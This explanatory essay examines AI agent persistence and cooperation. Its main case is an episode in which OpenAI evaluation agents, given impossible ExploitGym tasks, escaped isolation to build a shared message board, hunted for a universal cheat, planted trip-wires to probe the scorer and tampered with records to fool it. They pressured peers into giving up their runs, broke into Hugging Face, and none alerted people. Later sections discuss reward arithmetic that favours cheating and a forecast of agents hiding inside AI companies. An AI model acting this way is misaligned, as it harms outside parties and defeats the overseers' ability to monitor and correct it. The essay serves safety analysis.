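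Much of this activity began with people. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that whoever sets up an agent writes files specifying its beliefs, personality and posting rules, so the agent is more like a programmable character than an independent actor. The platform supplies more instruction files, and *Form Without Function* (2026) says every agent executes them. People also got past the check meant to keep them out and used the site for spam.

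Nobody knows how much of the rest was autonomous. *The Moltbook Illusion* estimated the share by treating regularly timed activity as a sign that an agent was acting alone. By this measure, 9.2% of agents were autonomous at peak activity before a temporary shutdown, and 47.9% in the burst after the site restarted. But a regular schedule doesn't show who chose the subject of a post, and *Let There Be Claws* (2026) holds that public records alone can't distinguish human prompting from agent autonomy.

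The agents did not organise much either. When one agent commented on another's post, the other almost never commented back, and reciprocity was 23 times lower than in human social networks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found a well-connected network but suggests that it may have been only a shallow imitation of human conversation. Moltbook's agents had no shared problem to solve and little reason to answer one another, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Investigators could also read the attacking agents' reasoning.

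### A test in which many tasks were impossible

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each task gives an agent a target program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Without any person telling them to, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

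The fullest public account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two members of METR's staff and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. It identifies several conditions that made the episode possible, one of which was that many tasks unintentionally had no honest solution. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* reports, citing OpenAI, that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). This share is smaller than the developers' estimate, so if that estimate is right, models must have received credit for some tasks without using the specified flaw.

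The instructions said that an agent would fail if it used any other route. An agent with an impossible task could therefore succeed only by breaking the rules, as in ImpossibleBench.

OpenAI also launched tens of thousands of agents at once and gave some of them budgets large enough to run for many days. An agent could end its run by submitting an answer, so those that kept working for days on a task they thought impossible were persistent in the sense used here. Around 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model OpenAI calls a "highly-persistent internal model", and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so size alone is unlikely to explain its behaviour. But the 95% share doesn't prove that the research model was more inclined to join, because the share depends on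 how many of the launched agents ran on each model.

Earlier agents had also left messages for one another. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the habit to 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note asking any other agent that found the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. On 27 June a security alert led OpenAI's responders to a message board that agents were using, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. An outage in early July prompted a second investigation. OpenAI then switched to a fresh copy of the software service where agents had left their messages. The switch erased the board, and OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July.

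The research model had trained while the earlier board existed, so it may have learned to look for other agents and work with them. One researcher also told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The July agents were not told to form a group, but forming one may not have been new behaviour for their model.

### How the message board grew

Late on 8 July, an agent working on a program called PhaseOne concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed other agents using the same software service and realised it could leave them a message there. The agent, which later named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, asked for ideas in its first message. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on its board. One of them wrote "We've found other agents!" in its chain of thought.

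Within four hours, the agents had a universal cheat that worked out the correct flag for any task, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the investigator from Redwood. METR believes that an agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting that flag. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had never put such a check in place, but the agents spent the following days trying to get past it.

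About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger remaining budget. It asked PHASEONE10841 for its notes. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the new agent could take over its research and sent a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent thanked it and skipped an inspection that the notes showed was already done. The handover happened without the coordinator or harness that would arrange it in an engineered team.

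This successor became the board's most important coordinator for the next two days. It complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of them on. It wrote about 20% of all assignments on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became more active. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

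However, most messages on the board were not orders. METR sorted the messages from 7–13 July by the labels agents gave them. The shares below exclude uncategorised entries, most of which seem to be fragments of files.

| Type of message | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information, ideas and replies | 37,386 | 50% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 26% |
| Results | 6,716 | 9% |
| Files | 5,161 | 7% |
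| Coordination, such as assignments and vetoes | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 | 4% |

The categories are rough, since a request can also assign work, but the board looks more like the flat teams with a shared forum than a hierarchy. Agents with identical tasks formed small teams, while dozens or hundreds of agents with different tasks worked on methods that might help them all. Some of this work involved tampering with the agents' own records, mostly to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. METR found only small successful tests of this, but couldn't rule out that it had missed more.

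### An experiment that passed from agent to agent

Agents were trying to find out how the scorer worked, but it ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. On 9 July an agent called 49903 proposed leaving behind a small program, a "trip-wire", that would send information about the scorer to the board after the agent that set it up had stopped. That agent would never see the result, and a faulty trip-wire could make the agent fail its task.

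Several agents that had nearly used up their budgets tried the idea that morning. Some set off their own trip-wires by accident and apologised to the board for the false alarm. A few eventually got genuine messages through, though most of these showed only that the scorer had run. Agent 49903 prepared a more ambitious version for its own submission, but deleted the trip-wire minutes before submitting because it decided that the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit to the others.

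Work on the idea had largely stopped by the time PHASEONE10841's successor read the early reports. The successor assigned the project to two new owners and later to a third, and told them to recruit agents that were running out of budget. The agents recruited on 10 July seem to have got nothing from the scorer. Early on 11 July the project recruited an agent called URI23816B, and at least half a dozen other agents gave it technical help. After URI23816B submitted its answer, its trip-wire reported the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Later agents used this to aim their own trip-wires more precisely.

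Two days of effort had produced only part of one command, but no agent could have learned even that alone, because each had to stop before its result arrived. The project also continued after its inventor had withdrawn and the early volunteers had ended their runs. Its persistence depended on the posts they had left and on a coordinator that thought the question was still worth pursuing.

### Owners, holds and vetoes

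The agents developed rules for working on shared files and tools. A file could have an *owner*, an agent that others were supposed to consult before changing the file. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to wait, or VETO to block a plan.

In one case, a team of agents had agreed that only one of them, B, would write to a shared storage area. B's file disappeared, and B didn't respond. A teammate, D, had a copy but was unsure whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. D looked at what another agent had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown to restoring the file, and restored it when nobody objected. B later returned and thanked D.

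A veto could also restrain the group. One agent considered emailing a researcher for access to a dataset, but first asked the board for consent. Another agent judged that this would be *social engineering* (manipulating a person to gain access) and vetoed it. The first agent seems to have obeyed. Both agents were on a board that existed largely for cheating, and METR thinks the agent that asked for consent probably also took part in the attack.

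Other conventions arose as the board became crowded. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody wrote to it. A few hours later another agent apparently reinvented the idea because the main list of messages had become too long, and this time it spread. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys. By the end of that day at least 19 agents had published keys, and they had signed 429 messages. A later set of agents that rediscovered the board also adopted the practice.

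These rules didn't always work. One agent proposed a risky step and said it would go ahead unless someone vetoed it, then waited only about 40 seconds. Another found that an unknown agent had changed its files despite a HOLD, and called that agent reckless or malicious. METR also found an agent that acted on a signed message apparently without checking the signature.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

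Some experiments needed a volunteer willing to fail its task. Early on 9 July, an agent reported that its computing environment had crashed and restarted. Other agents wanted to learn how to cause a restart because it might make their own tasks solvable. Agent 62370 urged agent 53927 to try a method that might end 53927's run permanently. Agent 53927 accepted, announced the test and never reported back. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat it.

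Coordinators later sought out volunteers systematically and sometimes pressured them. One volunteer promised to disable the program it was supposed to attack, even though doing so would almost certainly make the volunteer fail, and then tried to delay the experiment by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the result would "save hundreds". The volunteer wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but that fairness required it to continue. METR did not confirm whether the volunteer went through with the experiment.

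CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* reports that agents urged others to accept "permadeath", and quotes a software engineer who called some of the messages "cult like". In the exchange that METR describes, "permadeath" referred to the volunteering agent permanently losing the target program, and with it any chance of completing the task, rather than to the destruction of the model.

Many volunteers also thought they had little to lose. Some had almost no budget left. Others had already seen the flag for their task and believed the scorer would disqualify them for it, which the agents called being "poisoned". One poisoned agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run for an experiment, but agreed after others pressed it. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," it reasoned. "Sacrifice rational." Agent 49903, which still thought it had a good chance of passing, refused a much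 smaller risk.

On this evidence, agents were willing to help the group when they believed they had little to lose. METR found agents that took risks with no prospect of benefiting, and describes their reasoning as showing substantial altruism toward peers. But few of its examples involve an agent giving up a task it expected to complete. Agents probably lost more by helping than they thought, because no scorer was checking for poisoned agents, and a volunteer that already knew its flag could have passed by submitting it.

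### Why agents joined the attack

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the search for information about the scorer. PHASEONE10841 had noticed a restricted dataset there that might contain useful records of other agents' work, and asked on the board for help reaching it. Another agent took up the search and, early on 11 July, found a way to obtain private data from the company's servers. After a second agent confirmed this, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. By that afternoon, about 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack. New coordinators divided the work into what the agents called "lanes", and PHASEONE10841's successor played only a minor part.

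More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined. To find out why, METR had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and tag every apparent motive.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
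| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

The agents had between three and four tags each on average, so the table is a better guide to how often each reason came up than to how much it mattered. When an analyst tried to pick each agent's main motive, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% of agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%. Helping peers seems to have been a secondary reason for joining, even though agents often shared discoveries that didn't clearly benefit their own tasks. Only a quarter of the agents appeared to join because of an assignment or a division of labour, so orders from a coordinator explain less of the rush than the news on the board does.

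Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. The agent that became the leading coordinator hoped old records might contain something new, and noted that it had a large budget and could help others. Most agents were still trying to earn a passing score on an assignment a person had given them, as were the agents METR had earlier found cheating on hard tasks.

They also knew that attacking an outside company was not part of that assignment. METR checked 10 to 30 transcripts for this and often found agents acknowledging that their own or others' actions were unintended. It found no agent that thought the attack was an intended part of the test. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one agent reasoned after noting that the attack was outside the intended scope.

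METR describes one agent that refused to take part at all because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another refused on ethical grounds to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but went on using access it wasn't supposed to have. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting people, but none that tried. According to an AI analyst's summary, they thought that reporting wasn't their task or saw no easy way to reach anyone, and some posted about the problem on the message board instead.

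The attack ended without the agents deciding to stop. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of them stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the most important coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs, but doesn't know what it was. The agents' interest had also begun to fade, since the attack had revealed nothing useful about the scorer. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. One of them took an error message to mean the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered. ITWeb reports that agents then turned back to OpenAI's own systems and continued until 19 July, when OpenAI's monitoring flagged the activity.

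### What the group got wrong

The agents' largest project rested on the mistaken belief that the scorer was strict about how an agent had obtained the flag. PHASEONE10841 passed this belief to its successor along with its research, and the successor then organised hundreds of agents around the problem. The message board helped to spread the mistake. A newcomer working alone might have submitted the flag and passed, but agents warned new arrivals not to look at the flag for their own tasks, in case it disqualified them.

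The mistake was also hard to correct from inside the group. An agent that submitted its flag and passed had no ordinary way to tell the others, because its run had ended. The trip-wires were meant to solve this, but even those that worked didn't report to the board whether an answer had passed.

By the end of 13 July, the agents had found no general way past the check they imagined. ITWeb reports that, according to OpenAI, none of this activity improved the agents' evaluation scores. METR did not carefully examine what agents submitted when their budgets ran out, and many runs ended before the agents could submit anything.

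Several other projects depended on wrong guesses. After a wave of restarts in the agents' computing environments, one agent predicted, on very little evidence, when the next wave would come and told others to prepare. The prediction was wrong. Two days later, another agent made a similar prediction and persuaded others, including some working on the trip-wire experiment, to hurry for no reason. During the attack, PHASEONE10841's successor hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs the agents were supposed to exploit. It sent agents to look, but they found no connection, and the successor seemed to lose interest.

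METR nevertheless judges that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. The trip-wires support this, since they required another agent to receive the result. For the other milestones, the claim rests on judgment, because nobody compared the group with isolated agents given the same total budget, as Wang and colleagues did for their teams. METR says it is difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

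The overwritten files, ignored holds and mistaken identities make the agents look more like a hastily assembled organisation than a single mind, though they were unusually ready to help each other. The safety researcher David Krueger, quoted by CBS News, instead compares a swarm to bees that may be better understood as having one mind.

### How far the investigation can be trusted

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7–13 July. METR gives a formal start date of 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it read came from the later week. Its remit excluded the notes from May, the activity after 13 July and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI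 could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond the removals METR discloses.

OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which covered only around 30% of the relevant activity, and later expanded the set to about 1,300. To test the larger set, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random. It traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and probably identified the author of six more. METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

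But OpenAI had selected nearly all of these transcripts because the agents had used the board. If "tens of thousands" of agents means at least 20,000, the 1,200 that took part were no more than 6% of those launched. Some of the others must have had impossible tasks too. They may never have found the board, or may have found it and left, or admitted defeat. The investigation is good evidence of what agents did once they were in the group, but it can't show how an agent in this test usually responded to an impossible task.

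There was also too much text for three people to read, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, including one that missed a large amount of data and another that invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, so METR warns that their summaries may make the studied agents' reasoning look more innocent, and their teamwork more impressive, than it was.

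GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. METR noticed no case in which the model lied about what it had read, but isn't confident that METR would have caught one. This risk is smaller for the counts of messages and agents than for the accounts of motives, because investigators could check many of the counts against the board's records. The table of motives is among the weaker results because METR had no time to inspect the tags carefully.

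Outsiders have even less evidence. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a LessWrong commentary, criticises OpenAI's own report for quoting essentially none of the models' reasoning. METR's report does quote some, but OpenAI limited it to thirty verbatim excerpts, and the rest is paraphrased.

The investigators could not rerun the incident under different conditions either, because METR had no access to the research model. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and closed it to its own researchers as well. A rerun that let agents hand an impossible task to a person, as ImpossibleBench did, might show whether the July agents would have stopped or the research model would have persisted anyway.

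## How training, instructions and software produce persistence

Outsiders can't study the July research model, so they have to look for the sources of persistence in what developers publish about training, instructions and harnesses. OpenAI describes the model that uploaded its results to GitHub as "trained for long-running tasks", so the company wanted at least some of the model's persistence. It presumably wanted a model that would work for days on a hard problem, but this one would also spend an hour looking for a way past a restriction. Simple arithmetic about rewards shows how the same training could encourage both behaviours.

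### Why a reward for success favours another attempt

Reinforcement learning for agents often scores the end of a run, for example by checking whether a repaired program passes its tests. As an illustration, suppose the password agent has just failed. Success earns 1, and an honest report of failure earns $r$. Each further attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and costs $c$, which might be a small penalty for using more computing time. If the agent stops now, it gets $r$. If it makes one more attempt and reports honestly if that fails, it can expect

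$$p + (1-p)\,r - c$$

This is more than $r$ when

$$p(1-r) > c$$

Suppose success earns a reward of 1, and another attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.02$ but reduces the reward by $c = 0.005$. If an honest report earns nothing, the expected gain from another attempt is 0.02, four times $c$, so the agent does better by continuing. If an honest report earns 0.8, success adds only 0.2, and the expected gain falls to 0.004. This is less than $c$, so the agent does better by stopping.

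A failed attempt doesn't change any of these numbers, so if one more attempt is worthwhile, so is the one after it. An agent that continued until it succeeded would need 50 attempts on average, which would subtract 0.25 from its reward and leave 0.75. Stopping is better only if an honest report earns more than that.

In practice, repeated failure is also evidence that a task is impossible. Suppose the agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the task is impossible, and that if it is solvable, each attempt has a 2% chance of success. With no reward for honesty, another attempt is worthwhile as long as the agent thinks the task is at least 25% likely to be solvable. It would take 55 failures in a row for that probability to fall below 25%.

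Training makes behaviour more common if it received more reward on average, and the model doesn't have to calculate this itself. The resulting habit may carry over to situations where stopping would be better.

Stopping is even less attractive if the agent can get the reward by cheating, because $p$ is the probability of any result that the scorer accepts. Suppose the agent could write a program that only recognises the test cases, and that this would pass 30% of the time. Even if an honest report earns 0.8, the expected gain from cheating is 0.06, or twelve times the cost. Stopping would be the better choice only if an honest report earned more than 0.98.

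Detecting cheating deters it much more if honesty is also rewarded. Suppose a task has no honest solution, and an agent's attempt to cheat succeeds 30% of the time. A successful cheat earns a reward of 1, but the scorer catches nine out of ten and gives those nothing. If an honest report also earns nothing, the agent loses nothing by being caught, and the remaining 3% chance of a reward is still worth the effort of trying. If an honest report earns 0.8, cheating gives the agent a 3% chance of gaining 0.2 and a 27% chance of losing 0.8, so its expected reward is higher if it reports honestly.

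Rewarding honest failure can also discourage effort. With a reward of 0.8, the agent would abandon a repair it could eventually complete, and it might learn to report failure without trying. A developer would want to reward the report only when the agent had made a reasonable effort, but this is difficult to check except on tasks the developer knows to be impossible.

In ImpossibleBench, letting GPT-5 hand over a task sharply reduced its cheating. This is consistent with the arithmetic, but the experiment changed the model's options during a test, not its rewards in training. In its account of its long-running model, OpenAI doesn't say which tasks it trained the model on, how it scored them, what ended a run or whether it rewarded honest reports of failure.

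### What OpenAI has said about its training

OpenAI's later models suggest that training can also make an agent more likely to stop. OpenAI says in its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, that GPT-6 Astra generally stays coherent on long tasks better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but is also more likely to ask the user for clarification. It may therefore stop when a user expects it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. OpenAI gives no figures for either change. If this description is right, a model can get better at long tasks without becoming less willing to stop and ask the user.

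OpenAI has said more about how it trains agents to cooperate. The Decoder reported that the company was recruiting a multi-agent research team when o1 was its newest kind of model. *Noam Brown*, an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast (Patel, 2026), gives the reason. Brown said that reasoning models do better when they think for longer, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer that several agents could reach sooner by thinking in parallel.

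Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI trains models alongside other agents, giving them tools for sending messages and encouraging them to achieve objectives together. Brown called multi-agent behaviour "a very difficult thing to train".

Brown told Patel that OpenAI's agents can write messages directly into one another's context at any time. Brown recalled two agents that had reached different answers to a problem. They compared their reasoning until they agreed, and one then messaged the rest that it was changing its answer.

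Brown attributed the progress mainly to more general and powerful models. Understanding AI suspects that something else changed too, because Brown said the training was so difficult. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of its training involves several agents or how it divides the reward among them.

Whether agents help each other could depend heavily on how training divides the reward among them. In the illustration above, suppose the agent could raise a teammate's chance of success by two percentage points instead of making another attempt itself. If each agent is rewarded only for its own score, it gains nothing by helping. But if the whole team receives 1 when any member succeeds, and the agent has no other way to contribute, helping is worth as much to it as making another attempt. Training with a shared reward could therefore produce agents that sacrifice their own runs for others, as some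 did in July, though there is no public evidence that OpenAI trained the July model this way.

Outside commentators have inferred a link between this kind of training and the July attack. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* says the group's coherence was "likely due to multi-agent training", and Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that training with sub-agents may have contributed. A researcher's comments to METR about training for collaboration give these inferences some support. None of this shows how the agents would have behaved without that training.

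Published research could help to answer such questions for smaller models. In *Multi-Model Training for Multi-Agent Communication Skills*, a talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference, Stengel-Eskin described using reinforcement learning in games between a speaker and a listener to teach models to express the right amount of confidence and to respond sensibly to good and bad persuasion. In *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs*, kashif, mhassanch and colleagues (2026) give a reproducible example of training agents to communicate, though they caution that adding agents makes a system more complex and that communication doesn't automatically improve it. Their training run takes about five hours on two graphics chips and costs roughly $50, so outsiders could compare small models before and after such training.

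### Instructions to keep going

Developers can also tell a model to persist. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* includes a block of instructions, labelled "persistence", that begins by asking the model to "keep going until the user's query is completely resolved". If the model is uncertain, the instructions tell it to choose the most reasonable assumption, continue and record the assumption for the user to read afterwards, and never to hand the task back. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI also advised developers to stress "persistence and completeness". A suggested prompt for GPT-6 Astra tells the model to "persist until the user's intended goal is complete", with an exception for clearly destructive or irreversible actions.

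The GPT-5 guide also has instructions for making the model less persistent. One limits the model to two tool calls and lets it give an answer that "might not be fully correct". OpenAI advises developers to state when the agent should stop and how readily it should check with the user before different actions. A shopping agent, for example, should readily ask before paying but hardly ever before searching.

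An instruction never to hand a task back discourages an agent from admitting that a task is impossible. Developers who want persistence would do better to tell the agent what to do when it can find no legitimate way forward.

The same instruction can also affect two models differently. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had been telling older models to be thorough and get the full picture before replying. GPT-5 was thorough by default, and on small tasks the instruction often made it search repeatedly for information it didn't need. After Cursor softened the wording, its staff saw the model make better decisions about when to search. A developer who keeps an old prompt when switching to a new model may therefore get more persistence than intended.

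The block-stacking experiments showed that prompts have limits. OpenAI's guides show which instructions the company thinks are useful, but they don't report how much longer a model works when given those instructions.

### Software that restarts the agent

Some developers use software to keep a model working rather than relying on it to continue by itself. DreamHost's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles* describes a five-line script that gives Claude a prompt, tests the result and runs Claude again until the test passes. DreamHost says developers adopted the technique because agents would make visible progress and then stall, leaving people to finish the work.

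Anthropic released its own version, a plugin for Claude Code, in December 2025. According to Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* page, the plugin intercepts Claude's attempts to end a session and sends the original prompt again. Claude's changes to the files remain, so each new attempt can build on earlier work. The page lists 196,527 installs, though that figure doesn't show how often people use the plugin.

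Such a loop can greatly improve results without making the model any more persistent. If each session had a 30% chance of finishing a repair, independently of the others, five sessions would finish it 83% of the time, even if the model tried to stop after every one.

Harnesses also help agents keep working by preserving information. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a new way for Codex to keep and retrieve context when the context window fills up. If Astra completes longer jobs in the new Codex than an older model did in the old one, the improvement could come from the model, the harness or both.

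### How to separate the model from the harness

The clearest way to separate the effects of the model and the harness is to run each model in each harness, with the same tasks, instructions and budget. The table gives invented figures for how often each of two models is still working an hour after meeting an obstacle.

| | Harness that lets the model stop | Harness that restarts the model |
|---|---|---|
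| Older model | 10% | 90% |
| Newer model | 60% | 95% |

Someone who had seen only the older model in the first harness and the newer model in the second would see a rise from 10% to 95%. No fixed share of that rise can be attributed to the model, because the newer model adds 50 percentage points in the harness that lets it stop but only five in the one that restarts it. PushBench found a similar pattern in real tests, where a large gap between GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 nearly disappeared once the harness kept the records.

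To study cooperation, Anthropic had AI agents review the security of 15 open-source projects. It used a crossed design, running both Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 as groups of agents with a shared forum and as agents working in parallel without one. The same design would work for studying persistence if researchers recorded how the agents responded to failure as well as what they found.

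Less formal comparisons suggest that models do differ in persistence. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes a match between ten GPT-6.1 Sol agents and ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents. When a fault in their tools stopped them from breaking blocks, the GPT agents diagnosed it and shared workarounds, while several Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible. This is weak evidence because it concerns one fault in one game. Finding a workaround also takes skill, so the Claude agents may have been less able to solve the problem rather than quicker to give up.

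Logs of each time the model tried to stop would make any of these comparisons more informative. If a model works for ten hours without trying to stop, the persistence is largely its own, but if the harness overrides 40 final reports in that time, the persistence comes mostly from the software.

To isolate the effect of training, researchers would need to test versions of one model from before and after a training stage, using the same harness and giving each version a clear way to stop. Better still, they could train copies of one model on the same tasks, varying the reward for honestly reporting failure. If the arithmetic above describes real training, copies rewarded more for honest reports should give up sooner and cheat less. Usually only developers have the intermediate versions of leading models, so outside researchers would have to start with small models.

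### In what sense the behaviour is emerging

Researchers who train agents call a behaviour "emergent" when it arises from training without being specified, although "emerging" can suggest that nobody caused it. In an earlier experiment by OpenAI, agents played hide-and-seek and earned reward according to whether the hiders stayed hidden. As many as six distinct strategies appeared during training, although nothing directly rewarded the agents for exploring or for using the objects around them. The developers had chosen the goal, and the agents learned ways to reach it that the developers hadn't specified.

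OpenAI says that it trains for both long-running work and cooperation, so neither is simply emergent. It also says that GPT-6 Astra "is trained to be able to divide and delegate work to subagents". Training for a skill evidently doesn't determine how often a model will use it, since the model may still delegate less often than developers want, and OpenAI suggests a prompt to encourage it.

Cooperation among agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart is the best candidate for behaviour that spread beyond its intended setting. A model that has learned to ask teammates for help might look for teammates where nobody has provided any. But agents had been leaving each other notes during training since May. If the notes helped them earn reward, training may have directly reinforced the use of improvised channels, and OpenAI would have trained the July behaviour by accident.

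Brown has argued that the architecture was not the underlying problem. According to *88小时抵一个人思考4000年*, a Chinese summary of the Patel interview by 许 (Xu), Brown thinks the models themselves were misaligned and that cooperative agents can jointly pursue the wrong reward. The Cooperative AI Foundation similarly sees the danger as strong reward-seeking in a particular context, where many copies of a model are likely to go wrong together. This fits METR's finding that most agents that joined the attack did so to learn about the scorer. It doesn't explain why they kept trying for so long, which could reflect large budgets, training for long tasks or encouragement from other agents.

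Other July behaviour is even harder to trace. The agents' rules about owners, holds and vetoes could have come from human writing about organisations, from training with other agents or from reasoning about the problem itself. Finding out which would require access to the training tasks, the reward rules and earlier versions of the model. The agents' written reasoning might also help, but Brown warns that punishing a model for bad intentions in its chain of thought may teach it to hide them.

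## The dispute over whether persistence amounts to autonomy

People who disagree about whether the July agents were autonomous mostly agree on what the agents did. Mollick (2026), in *Agency and Agents*, defines agency as "the initiative to act" and regards the attack on Hugging Face as the most important evidence that AI now has it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, says the models had no autonomy or intent. The dispute is partly about what the words mean, and partly about why the agents behaved as they did and how reassuring it is that they were still working on a task someone had given them.

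### Bad engineering or a new kind of model

Khlaaf argues that the attack happened because OpenAI neglected basic engineering practices. She thinks crediting the models with autonomy is convenient for the company because it makes them look extremely powerful and excuses its own failures. In a post quoted by Common Dreams, she complained that people mistake a faulty reward function for autonomy when a system is doing a task it "was directed and given access to do". On this view, OpenAI gave its agents a test, tools and poor isolation, and they tried to pass by any route they could find.

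Much of the record supports her. Many of the tasks could not be solved honestly, and OpenAI kept testing after a security alert in June had led its staff to an earlier message board. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar asks why standard monitoring of network traffic didn't catch the agents, and recommends examining the harness closely before blaming the model.

But poor isolation explains only how the agents could reach one another and the internet, not why hundreds of them spent days doing so. If engineering were the whole explanation, different models in the same environment should behave alike. OpenAI's account of the NanoGPT contest is some evidence that they don't, though OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it compared. The long-running model may have got further than earlier ones because it was more persistent or more capable, but both are properties of the model.

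Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI was mistaken to rely on an assessment of the model's intent made at the start of the test, Ramesh (2026) reports in *When the sandbox won't hold*. A long task can create new risks as it proceeds, so Alabi wants developers to reassess an agent whenever it gains a new capability. This matters mainly for persistent agents, because the first assessment has little time to become outdated if an agent gives up after ten minutes.

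The writer Venkatesh Rao proposes an experiment that would help distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would correct OpenAI's security mistakes, then give a large population of agents separate, difficult tasks and a safe place to leave messages. If the agents organised themselves again, bad security would explain the escape but not the swarm. If they didn't, Khlaaf's explanation would look much stronger. Nobody seems to have published this experiment. Jones and Hauert's groups ran fairly similar experiments, but their agents had no separate tasks.

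Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, is far more alarmed. Patel quotes her as saying that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The earlier cases typically involved a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. Cotra thinks another such jump in scale, cooperation and ambition could motivate agents to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company, where they could compromise the systems meant to detect them and recruit later models.

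Cotra offers the 50% as an impression, and nobody has a scale on which to check it. Her forecast is easier to test. In late August she expected that leading agents would probably be able to establish such a hidden presence within six months, or by late February 2027. Evidence that similar agents stop once they can admit defeat would also weaken her case. ImpossibleBench found this effect in GPT-5, but nobody has reported the same test on the July research model.

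### Whether talk of autonomy serves the companies

Some people doubted that the incident was genuine. The robotics professor Hedvig Kjellström suggested in a Swedish newspaper that it might have been a publicity stunt to show how capable OpenAI's models were. The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects this in *Going rogue*. He worries that people who were convinced agents could never act outside their users' intentions are now dismissing the evidence as lies.

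Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, gives more specific reasons to doubt that the attack was a stunt. OpenAI's models broke into a partner company, OpenAI failed to notice for days, and law enforcement became involved. A stunt is also unlikely because Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Evidence that OpenAI arranged the attack would vindicate Kjellström's suggestion, but none has appeared.

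Inquirer's *AI models' loss of human control sparks 'told-you-so' moment* reports that some sceptics think the disclosure helps OpenAI by making its technology seem scarier. That may be so, but OpenAI's reasons for publishing and the effect on its reputation don't change what the agents did.

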